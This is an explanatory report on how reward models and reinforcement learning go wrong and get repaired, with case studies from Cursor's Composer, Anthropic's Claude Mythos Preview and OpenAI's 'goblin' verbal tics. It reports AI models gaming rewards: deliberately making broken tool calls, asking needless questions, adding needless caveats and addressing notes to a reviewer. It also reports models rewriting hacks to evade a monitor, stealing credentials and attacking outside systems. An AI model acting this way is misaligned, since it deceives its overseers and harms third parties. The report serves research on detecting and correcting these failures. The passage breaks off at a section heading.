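Alignment collapse seems to conflict with Wolf and colleagues' four-round experiment, in which retraining reduced overoptimisation. Gauthier and colleagues ran follow-up tests that suggest an explanation. They repeated the ten-number simulation with ordinary training and changed either the size of the reward model or the amount of data it kept.

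Increasing each layer of the reward model from 32 units to 256 largely eliminated the collapse. A small network may lose accuracy on other outputs when it adjusts to the latest ones, while a larger network can fit both. The reward model in the one-number example is an extreme case, because it is a straight line and can't represent a peak however many judgements it is trained on.

Ordinary training also approached the best output when the reward model kept the full history, but buffers of 1, 50 and 500 outputs did not reliably prevent collapse. Even the largest buffer covered only the last 2.5% of the simulation's 20,000 outputs.

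*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives some theoretical support for keeping old data. It proves that training each new model on the average of the two latest datasets, instead of the newest alone, lets retraining settle even when the feedback is up to about 15% stronger than the usual limit. The proof uses a different measure of sensitivity from the one Perdomo and colleagues use.

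The formula new θ = 10 + εθ shows how averaging can help. With ε = −1.2, retraining on the latest data gives 10, −2, 12.4 and −4.9, and the swings keep growing. Averaging the two latest datasets gives 10, 4, 1.6 and 6.6, and the values settle at about 4.5. With ε = 1.2, the values grow without limit under either method, because the old data push in the same direction as the new.

Khorsandi and colleagues also prove that using old data does not move the stable points, so it can help a system settle without improving where it settles. In the ten-number simulation, however, using the full history did improve the result, perhaps because the reward model still had to fit outputs from the whole path, including those near the peak.

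Discarded data can't be the whole explanation, because four rounds worked better than one even when Wolf and colleagues trained each reward model only on the latest judgements. In those runs, they restarted the policy from the original model each round. Gauthier and colleagues instead carried their policy forward through 4,000 rounds, which also went badly when Wolf and colleagues tried carrying theirs forward.

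The two sets of results are therefore compatible. More rounds can help when the reward model is large enough, is trained on old judgements as well as new ones, or scores a policy that starts afresh. They can do harm when a small reward model trained only on recent judgements scores a policy that never restarts. Gauthier and colleagues tested larger reward models and longer histories only with ordinary training, so it remains unclear whether FPO would add any benefit for a team that already keeps all its judgements.

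## Repairing the reward while training continues: Cursor and Anthropic

In the simulations by Gauthier and colleagues, problems arose when one policy continued through thousands of short rounds without a restart. Cursor, which makes a code editor, runs a similar loop on its commercial coding model, Composer. It collects programmers' reactions, trains the model on them and ships a new version as often as every five hours. Anthropic trains its Claude models on large collections of simulated tasks. In 2026 it discarded three days of one training run, and later stopped changing the tasks for about a month. At both companies, training had raised the reward in unwanted ways, and they chose different repairs.

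### When to suggest nothing

Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, was the first model Cursor trained on live feedback. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe the method in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025). Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so Tab has to learn when to show nothing. In 2022, GitHub's rival assistant, Copilot, used a separate small model to hide any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead used the reward to teach Tab itself when to make a suggestion.

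In a simplified version of that reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so training favours showing nothing below that level. The real reward also depends on a suggestion's size and on whether Tab can then suggest edits elsewhere in the code.

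The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Users therefore accepted roughly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but rejected fewer. If the old acceptance rate was 30%, for example, rejections fell from 700 to 487 for every 1,000 suggestions the old model would have made.

Acceptance is still only a proxy for usefulness. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally optimised Copilot for the highest acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. A closing bracket, for instance, is easy to accept but saves only one keystroke. GitHub now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code.

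### A new Composer every five hours

Composer is a coding model that reads files, runs commands and edits code across a project in response to a written request. Such models learn mainly in simulated environments. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer, so they added training on real sessions.

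Each cycle starts with billions of tokens of user interactions with the current version. Cursor turns the users' responses into rewards and uses them to adjust all of the model's parameters. It then runs the new version through a set of tests, including CursorBench, whose tasks come from its engineers' coding sessions. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor releases the new version to users, and their responses provide the rewards for the next cycle.

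Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 among users of Auto, the setting that chooses a model for them:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three measures improved, but Cursor doesn't report the starting rates, the number of users, any error margins, or how much these measures overlap with the rewards. If they overlap heavily, the gains are weak evidence of better code, just as favorable thumbs votes were weak evidence that the GPT-4o update was better.

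### Why the feedback has to be fresh

Training estimates the policy gradient from a sample of outputs, and the estimate is unbiased only if the sample comes from the version of the policy about to be updated. After an update, the old sample contains too many of the outputs that the policy has just learned to avoid. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users before it can collect suitable data for the next step. For Tab, this took 1.5 to 2 hours.

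Old data can also push a policy past the point where a behaviour helps. Suppose users are happiest when Composer asks a clarifying question in 10% of conversations, and it currently asks in 4%. Each update moves the rate by three points in whichever direction the feedback indicates. With fresh feedback, the rate goes from 4% to 7% to 10% and stays there. If the feedback always comes from two versions earlier, the rate continues to 13% and 16%, because users of the earlier versions wanted more questions. It then falls back to 4% and starts again. Jackson and colleagues give a similar reason for staying on-policy, namely that stale data makes training more likely to overdo a behaviour.

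A slow cycle can also be on-policy, as long as the team makes only one update per cycle. A five-hour cycle allows more of these updates, about 33 a week.

Another option is to reweight old outputs by how much more or less likely they have become, as Ackermann and colleagues do for comparisons. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, show why this works only for small changes. The correct weight for a whole answer multiplies together the changes in probability of all its tokens, but the result varies too much to use. Common training methods correct each token separately, which amounts to adding the changes instead of multiplying them. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 0.01% more likely, adding gives a weight of 1.100 and multiplying gives 1.105, which is close. At 1% per token, adding gives 11 and multiplying gives about 21,000.

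In their experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model, on-policy training with a simple correction was the most stable. Making several updates from one batch of outputs required extra safeguards, including *clipping*, which ignores updates to tokens whose probability has already moved too far. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *BAPO* that training became less stable, and sometimes collapsed, as the data got older. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), accuracy fell as the researchers reused outputs for up to 16 updates, with or without their proposed correction.

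Old data can still be useful, however. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces the collapse to updates that further penalise tokens the policy has already become much less likely to produce. With looser clipping, a model still learned well at first from very old outputs. That model was specialised in mathematics, where an update doesn't change whether an old answer is correct. But a programmer's reaction to an earlier version of Composer may not apply to the current one.

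Cursor may find it harder to keep its data fresh as Composer takes on longer tasks. Users currently respond within an hour of a suggested edit. If they return only every few hours to check finished work, their feedback will be clearer because it concerns a complete result, but there will be less of it and it will arrive later.

### Two gaps in Composer's reward

Composer often has to call a tool, such as a command that reads a file. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures didn't count against it. The table shows this incentive, using invented payoffs of +1 for success and −1 for failure.

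| Choice | Task with a 90% chance of success | Task with a 30% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt the task | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| Broken call, example discarded | 0 | 0 |
| Broken call, counted as a failure | −1 | −1 |

On the harder task, a broken call is worth 0.4 more than a real attempt. The habit could spread even though broken calls were left out of training, probably because training made failed attempts less likely and some of that probability went to broken calls, which training did not discourage. Cursor repaired the reward by including broken calls as negative examples. A real attempt is then the better choice whenever it has any chance of success.

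The second gap concerned editing. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Over time it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Cursor wants such questions when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply.

Cursor hasn't published the quirk. A reward that penalised bad edits but gave nothing for good ones would have this effect, as a second invented example shows:

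| Choice | Clear request (95% chance of a good edit) | Ambiguous request (40% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Edit, with −1 for a bad edit and 0 for a good one | −0.05 | −0.60 |
| Ask a question | 0 | 0 |
| Edit, with −1 for a bad edit and +1 for a good one | +0.90 | −0.20 |

With penalties alone, asking is better than editing even when the request is clear. Once good edits are rewarded, asking is better only when the request is ambiguous. Tab's reward already works this way, since an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, so showing a suggestion is better than showing nothing once acceptance is likely enough. Cursor saw through monitoring that editing had fallen and changed the reward function to stabilise it, but gives no details of the change.

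Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes similar patches during simulated training. Composer began to write long passages of reasoning into code comments, and at one point it used no tool except the terminal. The team occasionally responds to such behaviour by adding a reward term while training continues. It also leaves out GRPO's division by the spread of rewards. When every attempt at a task is equally correct, that division could let a small term for tidy comments dominate.

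When a session contains hundreds of steps, changing the overall reward is an imprecise way to correct a single mistake, because one call to a nonexistent tool barely affects the final score. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a method that targets the step where the mistake occurs. The team inserts a hint just before the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's output probabilities. It then trains the model, at that step only, to give similar probabilities without the hint.

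### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more ways to exploit its reward, because every stage from data collection to scoring can have gaps. But they argue that live training also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a cheat just produces a higher score. Real users are trying to get work done, so an exploit that doesn't help them can alert developers to a flaw in the training system.

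Some cheats depend on artificial tasks. In one kind of exercise for Composer 2.5, software deletes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it. The model once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file instead of working it out. When a real user asks for a new feature, there is no deleted copy for the model to find. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Composer 2's research lead, says that a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently in the simulation. Training on real sessions avoids that difference.

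However, neither gap in Composer's reward clearly supports the argument. Monitoring of editing rates revealed the excess of questions, and Cursor doesn't say who or what revealed the broken tool calls. Both may well have annoyed users, but that annoyance could influence training only through Cursor's rules for turning behaviour into reward, and one of those rules discarded the relevant examples.

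The argument also applies only to faults that users notice in time. If Composer writes a date function that fails on 29 February, the user may keep the edit and send no complaint, so the code counts as a success until the next leap year. A security hole could stay hidden even longer. A drop in dissatisfied messages also may not mean that the code has improved, because some users may have given up and fixed it themselves.

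Jackson and colleagues explicitly assume that the reward captures what users want, in which case raising it makes the model better by definition. But that assumption fails whenever a model hacks its reward, so the problem of designing a reward that captures what users want remains unsolved. Users can also want the wrong thing, as when their votes favoured the flattering GPT-4o update.

Cursor relies on tests as well as users. Besides CursorBench, it has separate tests for ambiguous requests and for questions the model should answer without changing the code. A model that always asked clarifying questions would pass the test for ambiguous requests but fail ordinary coding tasks, so the tests are more informative together. But if dozens of versions a week have to pass the same tests, the process gradually selects for versions that happen to do well on them. Cursor limits this problem by regularly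 adding new and harder tasks to CursorBench.

### Anthropic discards three days of training

Anthropic trains Claude in many *environments*, each of which combines a task, the tools to work on it and a rule for scoring the result. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes an intervention in February during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. Staff had noticed that the model addressed notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also kept adding excessive disclaimers and caveats, gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty.

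The company doesn't describe the honesty reward in detail, but the incentive resembles the one behind Composer's questions. If a grader deducts points for overconfident claims but not for needless caveats, adding a caveat can raise the score but never lower it. With too many caveats, readers can't tell which ones matter.

Anthropic returned to a version saved before the model had learned these habits, and lost three days of training. It also changed the environments to keep the model from relearning them. Changing the environments alone might not have been enough. The habit of writing notes to the reviewer, for example, came from tasks whose prompts did include a reviewer, but it had already spread to other tasks. Correcting the original tasks would have removed the source of the habit without penalising it elsewhere.

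### A month without changes to the environments

By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. Automated review flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to judge each flag, and problems accumulated faster than staff could fix them. The company had also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its reasoning.

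In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. Engineers rebuilt the underlying software and wrote a specification that rewards and environments now have to meet. Each environment's owners tested and repaired it, and every repaired environment needed a new certification before it could enter another training run. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix and reinstated them only after repairs.

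The 10% figure includes broken tasks and misconfigurations as well as opportunities for reward hacking, so it doesn't mean that a tenth of the environments taught Claude to cheat. It may also be too low, because Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, and some flawed environments escaped detection. Anthropic says that it stopped changing the environments during the freeze, but it may have continued training in them.

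Anthropic did later pause training of pre-release models in its higher-risk environments for several weeks, after Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) compares this with a two-week pause in reinforcement learning at OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring tools now alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and trigger a pause if staff can't resolve the alert in that time.

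An experiment at Anthropic suggests why flawed environments justify such delays. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a Claude model on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulated security tests, the model then stole credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. Before this training, the model never made such attacks. In tests without an obvious grader, however, the trained model seemed well behaved, so ordinary evaluations would probably have missed the change. The experiment concentrated known flaws in one training run, so it doesn't show how much harm a smaller share of flawed environments would do in a normal training mix.

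### Checks that stay out of training

Anthropic avoids subtracting points whenever a monitor flags cheating, though that would be the simplest response. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) explains that a model trained on a test may learn to pass it in a narrow way, so that the result no longer indicates how the model behaves elsewhere.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 attempts involve cheating, and a monitor catches 90 of them. If training penalises every flagged attempt, the kinds of cheating the monitor catches become rare. The other 10 attempts still earn their reward, so the kinds it misses may become more common. The monitor's count falls close to zero even though the model is still cheating.

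Correcting the environment avoids this problem. If a program can pass a coding test by printing the expected answer, a better test removes the reward for doing so, whether or not the monitor would have detected it. The monitor remains useful because the model has had no direct training to evade it.

Anthropic has tested whether a model can disguise reward hacks from a monitor. Its monitoring detected about 90% of a set of known hacks often enough to treat them as severe problems. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite records of the reliably detected hacks to make them harder to spot. After a single rewrite, all of them still counted as severe. When the model could make up to 50 attempts and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% no longer did. Training against a monitor would allow far more than 50 attempts, though the model would normally receive only a score, not the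 monitor's reasoning. In a correction three days later, Anthropic said the exercise covered one key component of the monitoring, not the full system.

The company still acts on what its monitors find, but it never trains against its monitoring, audits or checks on deployed models. When these reveal a problem, staff build a small separate test that recreates it and use that test to develop a repair. The training data for the repair come from a source separate from both. If the monitoring, audits and checks then show the problem less often, the model has probably learned something broader than how to pass one test.

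An earlier model refused too many requests for help with AI safety research. Staff traced this to an imbalance in other training data, which had taught the model to refuse prompts written in a certain style. They corrected the imbalance without training on any safety research requests, so those requests remained a fair test of the repair.

This separation depends on careful engineering. A technical error let reward code read the model's chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that checking 100 random examples of what the reward code received would probably have exposed the error. If 8% of episodes are affected, a random sample of 100 misses all of them only about once in 4,000 tries, though the reviewer would still need to know what to look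 for.

A check can fail even if nobody has trained a model against it. Anthropic later assessed the security incidents by running new monitors on the records. The monitors would have missed the most worrying case, in which a model attacked real systems while insisting that it was in a simulation, because they too accepted its reasoning. The company has since added a separate test for biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justify carrying on. More alignment training reduced this tendency on the test, which Anthropic had kept out of training.

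### Patching, rolling back and freezing

| Repair | Time needed | Main cost | What stays in the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the reward and keep training | As little as one cycle once staff know the cause | Diagnosis, and the risk of creating another gap | The habit, until further training reverses it |
| Roll back and retrain | Quick to restore, but the run has to repeat the lost training | Useful learning since the saved version | Everything learned before the saved version, and nothing after it |
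| Freeze the environments | About a month at Anthropic | Staff time and delayed improvements | Everything already learned |

Correcting the reward during training works well for a bad habit that is still common and has a clear cause. If Composer makes broken tool calls in 10% of 10,000 sessions, the corrected reward can penalise 1,000 examples. Once the rate has fallen to 0.01%, 10,000 sessions contain only one example, so the remaining broken calls disappear slowly. A correction can also come too late if a policy has almost stopped making edits, because training then has few good edits left to reinforce. Similarly, Wolf and colleagues' collapsed policies no longer produced enough variety to recover.

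Rolling back removes a habit from the parameters completely, even where nobody has noticed it, but only if someone saved a version from before the habit began. The later the habit is detected, the more training has to be discarded. Anthropic lost three days with Mythos Preview, but it did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to exploit rewards until late in training, when going back far enough would presumably have meant discarding much of the run. For Cursor, three days would be about 14 versions. Rolling back without correcting the reward would probably only postpone the problem, because the repeated training would favour the same habit.

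A freeze prevents new flaws while staff fix the old ones, which makes sense when flaws appear faster than staff can patch them individually. It does not correct a model that has already learned from a flawed environment. A team could combine all three measures by rolling back the affected model, patching the reward that caused the trouble, and freezing further changes while it looks for similar faults.

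None of these repairs can withdraw what an affected model has already written. When OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, for instance, it restored the old model but couldn't take back the advice users had received. A model's text can also pass its habits to later models trained on it. Early in Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic used transcripts from older Claude models, which had learned from the transcripts of still older ones.

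## A reward term that spread across model generations: creature words in ChatGPT

Between November 2025 and April 2026, the words "goblin" and "gremlin" became steadily more common in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI traced the increase to a reward term that it had applied only to one optional personality. The words spread to conversations without that personality. They then appeared in a new model that never had the personality as an option, probably in part because its training data included text written by earlier models. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the investigation and the company's response.

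### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

| Date | Model | What OpenAI saw and did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Mentions rose further, mostly in the "Nerdy" personality, which OpenAI retired in the middle of the month |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Mentions rose again, although this model never had the Nerdy personality |

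The first measurement depended on luck. Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. The 175% rise means that "goblin" became 2.75 times as common, but OpenAI gives no absolute rates. If the word had appeared once in 100,000 answers before, for example, it would still have been very rare. The company did not find the result especially alarming.

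After the launch of GPT-5.4, a second analysis found that mentions were concentrated among people who had chosen the Nerdy personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses contained about 78 times as many mentions as other responses did ((66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5)).

This ratio showed OpenAI where to look, but it didn't identify the cause. The personality's system prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", which would encourage whimsical metaphors even without a special reward. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may also ask more about fantasy games.

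### Auditing the reward

OpenAI suspected that training the model to follow personality instructions was amplifying the habit. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't, and to check which reward signals scored the first group higher.

If outputs are compared across different tasks, a reward term that scores stories higher than computer code will seem to favour goblins, because stories mention them more often. Comparing outputs for the same task avoids this mistake. Suppose several answers explain how a web browser stores passwords. If those that mention a goblin average 0.70 on a reward term and those that don't average 0.62, the topic can't explain the difference.

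The reward term OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It favoured outputs with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, whereas a term with no connection to these words would favour them in about half. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were, but the smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 in favour. If those 21 datasets were independent, 16 or more would favour the creature words by chance about 1.3% of the time. Because the term belonged to the personality in which the mentions were already concentrated, this is much stronger evidence than it would be if the audit had simply picked the most extreme of many reward terms.

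The percentage also doesn't measure the size of the advantage, but even a small one can make creature words several times more common. Suppose 1% of Nerdy answers mention a goblin and those answers score 0.1 points higher on average. With a KL penalty of strength β = 0.05, the policy that maximises the objective mentions goblins in about 7% of answers.

The reward term may have responded to the creature words themselves or to the playful style around them. OpenAI could distinguish the two by replacing "goblin" with a neutral word in the same answers and scoring them again, but its account doesn't mention such a test. The words would spread in either case, because reinforcement learning raises the probability of a whole rewarded answer, including words that didn't affect its score.

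OpenAI could look directly at the reward scores, but outsiders can rarely trace a verbal habit this far. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) discusses earlier work by Juzek and Ward on the overuse of words such as "delve" and "intricate". They found no evidence that the models' architecture, raw training data or method of choosing each word caused the overuse. Their comparisons of models were consistent with RLHF playing a role, but did not settle whether it did.

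### From one prompt to the others

The audit explained why goblins appeared under the Nerdy prompt, but not why they appeared elsewhere. OpenAI therefore tracked the rate of creature words during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, although the reward applied only when the prompt was used.

Equal proportional growth can hide how far a habit has spread. If the rate of goblin mentions rises from 1.56% to 7.8% with the Nerdy prompt and from 0.02% to 0.1% without it, both rates have grown fivefold, but the rate with the prompt is still 78 times as high. The concentration of goblins in Nerdy responses was therefore not evidence that the habit had stayed there.

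The model uses the same parameters under every prompt, so some carry-over from the Nerdy training is unsurprising. But other parts of the training could also have raised the rate of creature words in answers given without the Nerdy prompt. A matching run without the Nerdy reward would have settled this, but OpenAI reports none. The company concludes only that the evidence "suggests" a transfer from the Nerdy training.

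Controlled experiments have since shown when such transfer happens. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models to mention goblins. They used *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and every example contained a goblin. They trained each model under one fixed system prompt, then tested it under many others. They also trained models on three other behaviours, producing 120 fine-tuned models in total across 15 training prompts.

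When Qwen3-4B learned the habit under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. Training under more distinctive prompts confined the habit much better. In one comparison, the rates averaged 63.8% and 0.4% across three such prompts. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to how far a prompt shifts the network's internal activity from its usual state. The larger the shift before training, the more the habit stayed with the prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for the other model, Llama-3.1-8B.

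One of the prompts was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. After training with it, the goblin rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the others. This can still fit OpenAI's explanation, because even a 0.4% rate under other prompts matters when most traffic uses them. With Nerdy at 2.5% of responses, rates of 63.8% and 0.4% would put about a fifth of all mentions outside Nerdy, compared with the actual figure of a third in ChatGPT.

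Earlier training also affected how far the habit spread. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to mention goblins, using no system prompt. It then mentioned them in 46.4% of answers under other prompts. A second round of training, under a distinctive prompt, raised this to 68.0%. With the second round alone, the rate was only 0.4%. If ordinary training data had already taught OpenAI's models some creature words, the Nerdy reward could have spread them much further than it would have in a model without that earlier training.

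These goblin experiments used imitation, whereas OpenAI used a reward, so an experiment by Zhao and colleagues offers a closer comparison. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed grader, which gave the model full marks if it wrote its own test function that always passed. The model never did this before training. Afterwards, it cheated on 49.8% of problems under the training prompt and on 53.6% when instructed not to.

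Other studies found that rewarded cheating carried over to different tasks. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), two models trained in coding environments that rewarded cheating then cheated 52% and 13% of the time on separate coding problems with contradictory tests, compared with 0.5% and 6.4% after ordinary coding training. The second model's increase was modest, so the amount of transfer depends heavily on what a model learned before. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) found transfer between quite different behaviours. Rewarding a model for gaming code tests raised its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, and rewarding sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%.

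### From one model's answers to the next model's data

Creature words could also spread through training data. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favours a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contain the word "goblin", and the model then uses the word more often. Some of those answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model even more likely to use it.

The direct evidence is that OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also found that the model overused the words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The rise in GPT-5.5, which had no Nerdy personality, also fits the explanation. But OpenAI didn't report training a model with and without these examples, so outsiders can't tell how much they contributed. Zhao and colleagues' experiments show that imitation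 can teach the habit, though they used data with a far higher concentration of goblins than OpenAI's presumably had.

Imitation alone should preserve a word's frequency, which grows only if something selects answers that contain the word. Suppose Nerdy answers are 2.5% of traffic but 20% of the fine-tuning data. At the invented rates, 7.8% of Nerdy answers and 0.1% of others mention a goblin, so about 1.6% of the fine-tuning examples do. A model that learns to imitate these examples without the Nerdy prompt would use the word in ordinary conversations about 16 times as often as its predecessor did. This is almost the reverse of model collapse, in which rare cases fade, because a reward had first made a rare word more common.

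### What each remedy changed

OpenAI's quickest remedy for ChatGPT was to retire the Nerdy personality. This removed the prompt that most strongly brought out creature words, and mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. If former Nerdy conversations had the same rate as all the others, total mentions would fall by about 66%. The remaining third came from conversations that had never used the prompt, and retiring it did not change the model's parameters.

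The company also deleted the reward term from training. This removed the incentive to mention creatures but did not penalise mentioning them, whereas Cursor had penalised Composer's broken tool calls. A model that has already learned to mention goblins may keep doing so without the reward, particularly if its fine-tuning examples still contain them.

OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause of the creature words, and the training data contained them. OpenAI doesn't say when during that training it deleted the reward term. Going back to an earlier version just to remove harmless words would have been expensive.

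OpenAI filtered data containing creature words out of future training. A filter can stop one model's habit from reaching the next, but it catches only the words on its list and may remove good answers about folklore or real pigeons. For example, a filter that removed every mention of an animal, including frogs, would have discarded mostly legitimate text.

Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt. The instruction, quoted in full in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, bans talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". According to Slashdot, the ban appears twice in the more than 3,500 words of instructions for GPT-5.5 but is absent from the instructions for earlier models. Gizmodo's *‘The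 Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* recounts that the ban became public when OpenAI posted the Codex code on GitHub. The company published its explanation soon afterwards.

Like the revised system prompt for GPT-4o, the instruction left the trained habit in place, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction. An instruction may also fail to suppress a habit fully. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to accept every harmful request, then told it in the prompt to refuse them. It still accepted 26.2%, while the model without this training accepted none.

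They also tested a way to prevent the spread during training by adding a KL penalty only to answers without a system prompt. This left the model free to change under the training prompt. In the goblin experiment with the "helpful assistant" prompt, the penalty cut Qwen3-4B's rate under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0%. A company could use the same penalty to keep training for one personality from changing its ordinary chatbot.

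In the programming experiment, the penalty reduced cheating to at most 0.2%, even under the training prompt, where cheating still earned full marks. An ordinary KL penalty also eliminated cheating, but seemed to preserve less of the accuracy improvement. The accuracy differences were a few percentage points and varied between runs, so the first penalty's advantage in accuracy is less certain than its effect on cheating.

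### Following a habit across versions

OpenAI contrasts the goblins with faults that make a test score drop or a training metric jump. An occasional goblin would not cause an ordinary test to fail, because a correct answer that mentions one is still correct, and some users liked them. This was policy drift, and comparing each model only with its predecessor makes such drift easy to miss. A rule that flagged any word whose use had tripled since the previous model would have missed a rise of 175%. Three such rises in a row would make the word about 21 times as common and leave it unflagged, but a comparison with the original model would have caught the change after the second rise.

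Detecting a change in how often a rare word appears also takes a large sample. If a word appears in one answer in 10,000, a test of 1,000 answers will usually contain no examples, before or after a rise of 175%. In a million answers, the count would go from about 100 to 275. Companies have that much data from ordinary use, but changes in what people ask can also change the count. A popular new fantasy game might double the mentions of goblins without any change in the model.

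*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a tic as a recurring expression only weakly tied to what the situation calls for. The paper proposes recording the share of responses that contain the expression, separately for each model, language and type of task. A second figure counts only responses in which a judge finds the expression unnecessary. If 30 of 1,000 answers mention goblins and the mention is unnecessary in 24 of them, the figures are 3% and 2.4%. A fantasy game would raise the first figure much more than the second. The paper also recommends reporting length, because longer answers give any word more chances to appear.

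Older models often remain available, so researchers can give the same questions to several generations at once. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares rule-breaking in 44 model versions, including GPT-4.1 from April 2025 and Gemini 4 Argon from October 2026. But for verbal tics, Wu, Li and colleagues found few comparable measurements of the newest models. OpenAI's account ends with GPT-5.5, so it doesn't show whether deleting the reward term and filtering the data kept the creature words out of later models' responses.

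A model's name may not identify the version that produced an answer. In September 2026, the Chinese company Xiaomi replaced its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model with one that repeated itself less, but kept the same name for developers. Anyone tracking a habit in that model would have needed the date of each answer to know which version produced it.

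## When people's preferences or the setting change

A reward can match what people want when training begins and later go out of date. Suppose annotators comparing summaries of work meetings prefer a full page in January but five lines by June. Whether a team should retrain on June's judgements depends on why they differ from January's.

| Cause | In the example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The setting changed | Meetings have become shorter | The same annotators judge January's pairs again and make the same choices |
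| People changed their minds | Everyone has less time to read | Newly recruited annotators judge January's pairs and now prefer the short versions |
| People learned by judging | After fifty summaries, annotators realise they only use the list of decisions | Annotators see different summaries first, chosen at random, and then grade the same later ones differently |
| The system changed people | Months of short summaries have made long ones feel wrong | Some users stay on the old version, chosen at random, and later answer the same questions differently |

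Several causes can operate at once. People also contradict themselves by chance, so a team needs a baseline for how often annotators repeat their own choices after a short gap. If they do so 85% of the time after a day and 84% after six months, their preferences have hardly changed. If the second figure is 65%, something other than chance has changed. New recruits are an uninfluenced comparison group only if they haven't been using the same system at home, which is hard to arrange for a popular chatbot.

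Each cause needs a different fix. If the setting changed, old judgements are still right about old cases, and the team should train the reward model on examples of the new ones. If people changed their minds, their old judgements are out of date and should count for less. If annotators learned by judging, someone should correct their early grades. And if the system itself changed people's preferences, the team has to decide whether to follow the new preferences at all.

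### When the setting changes

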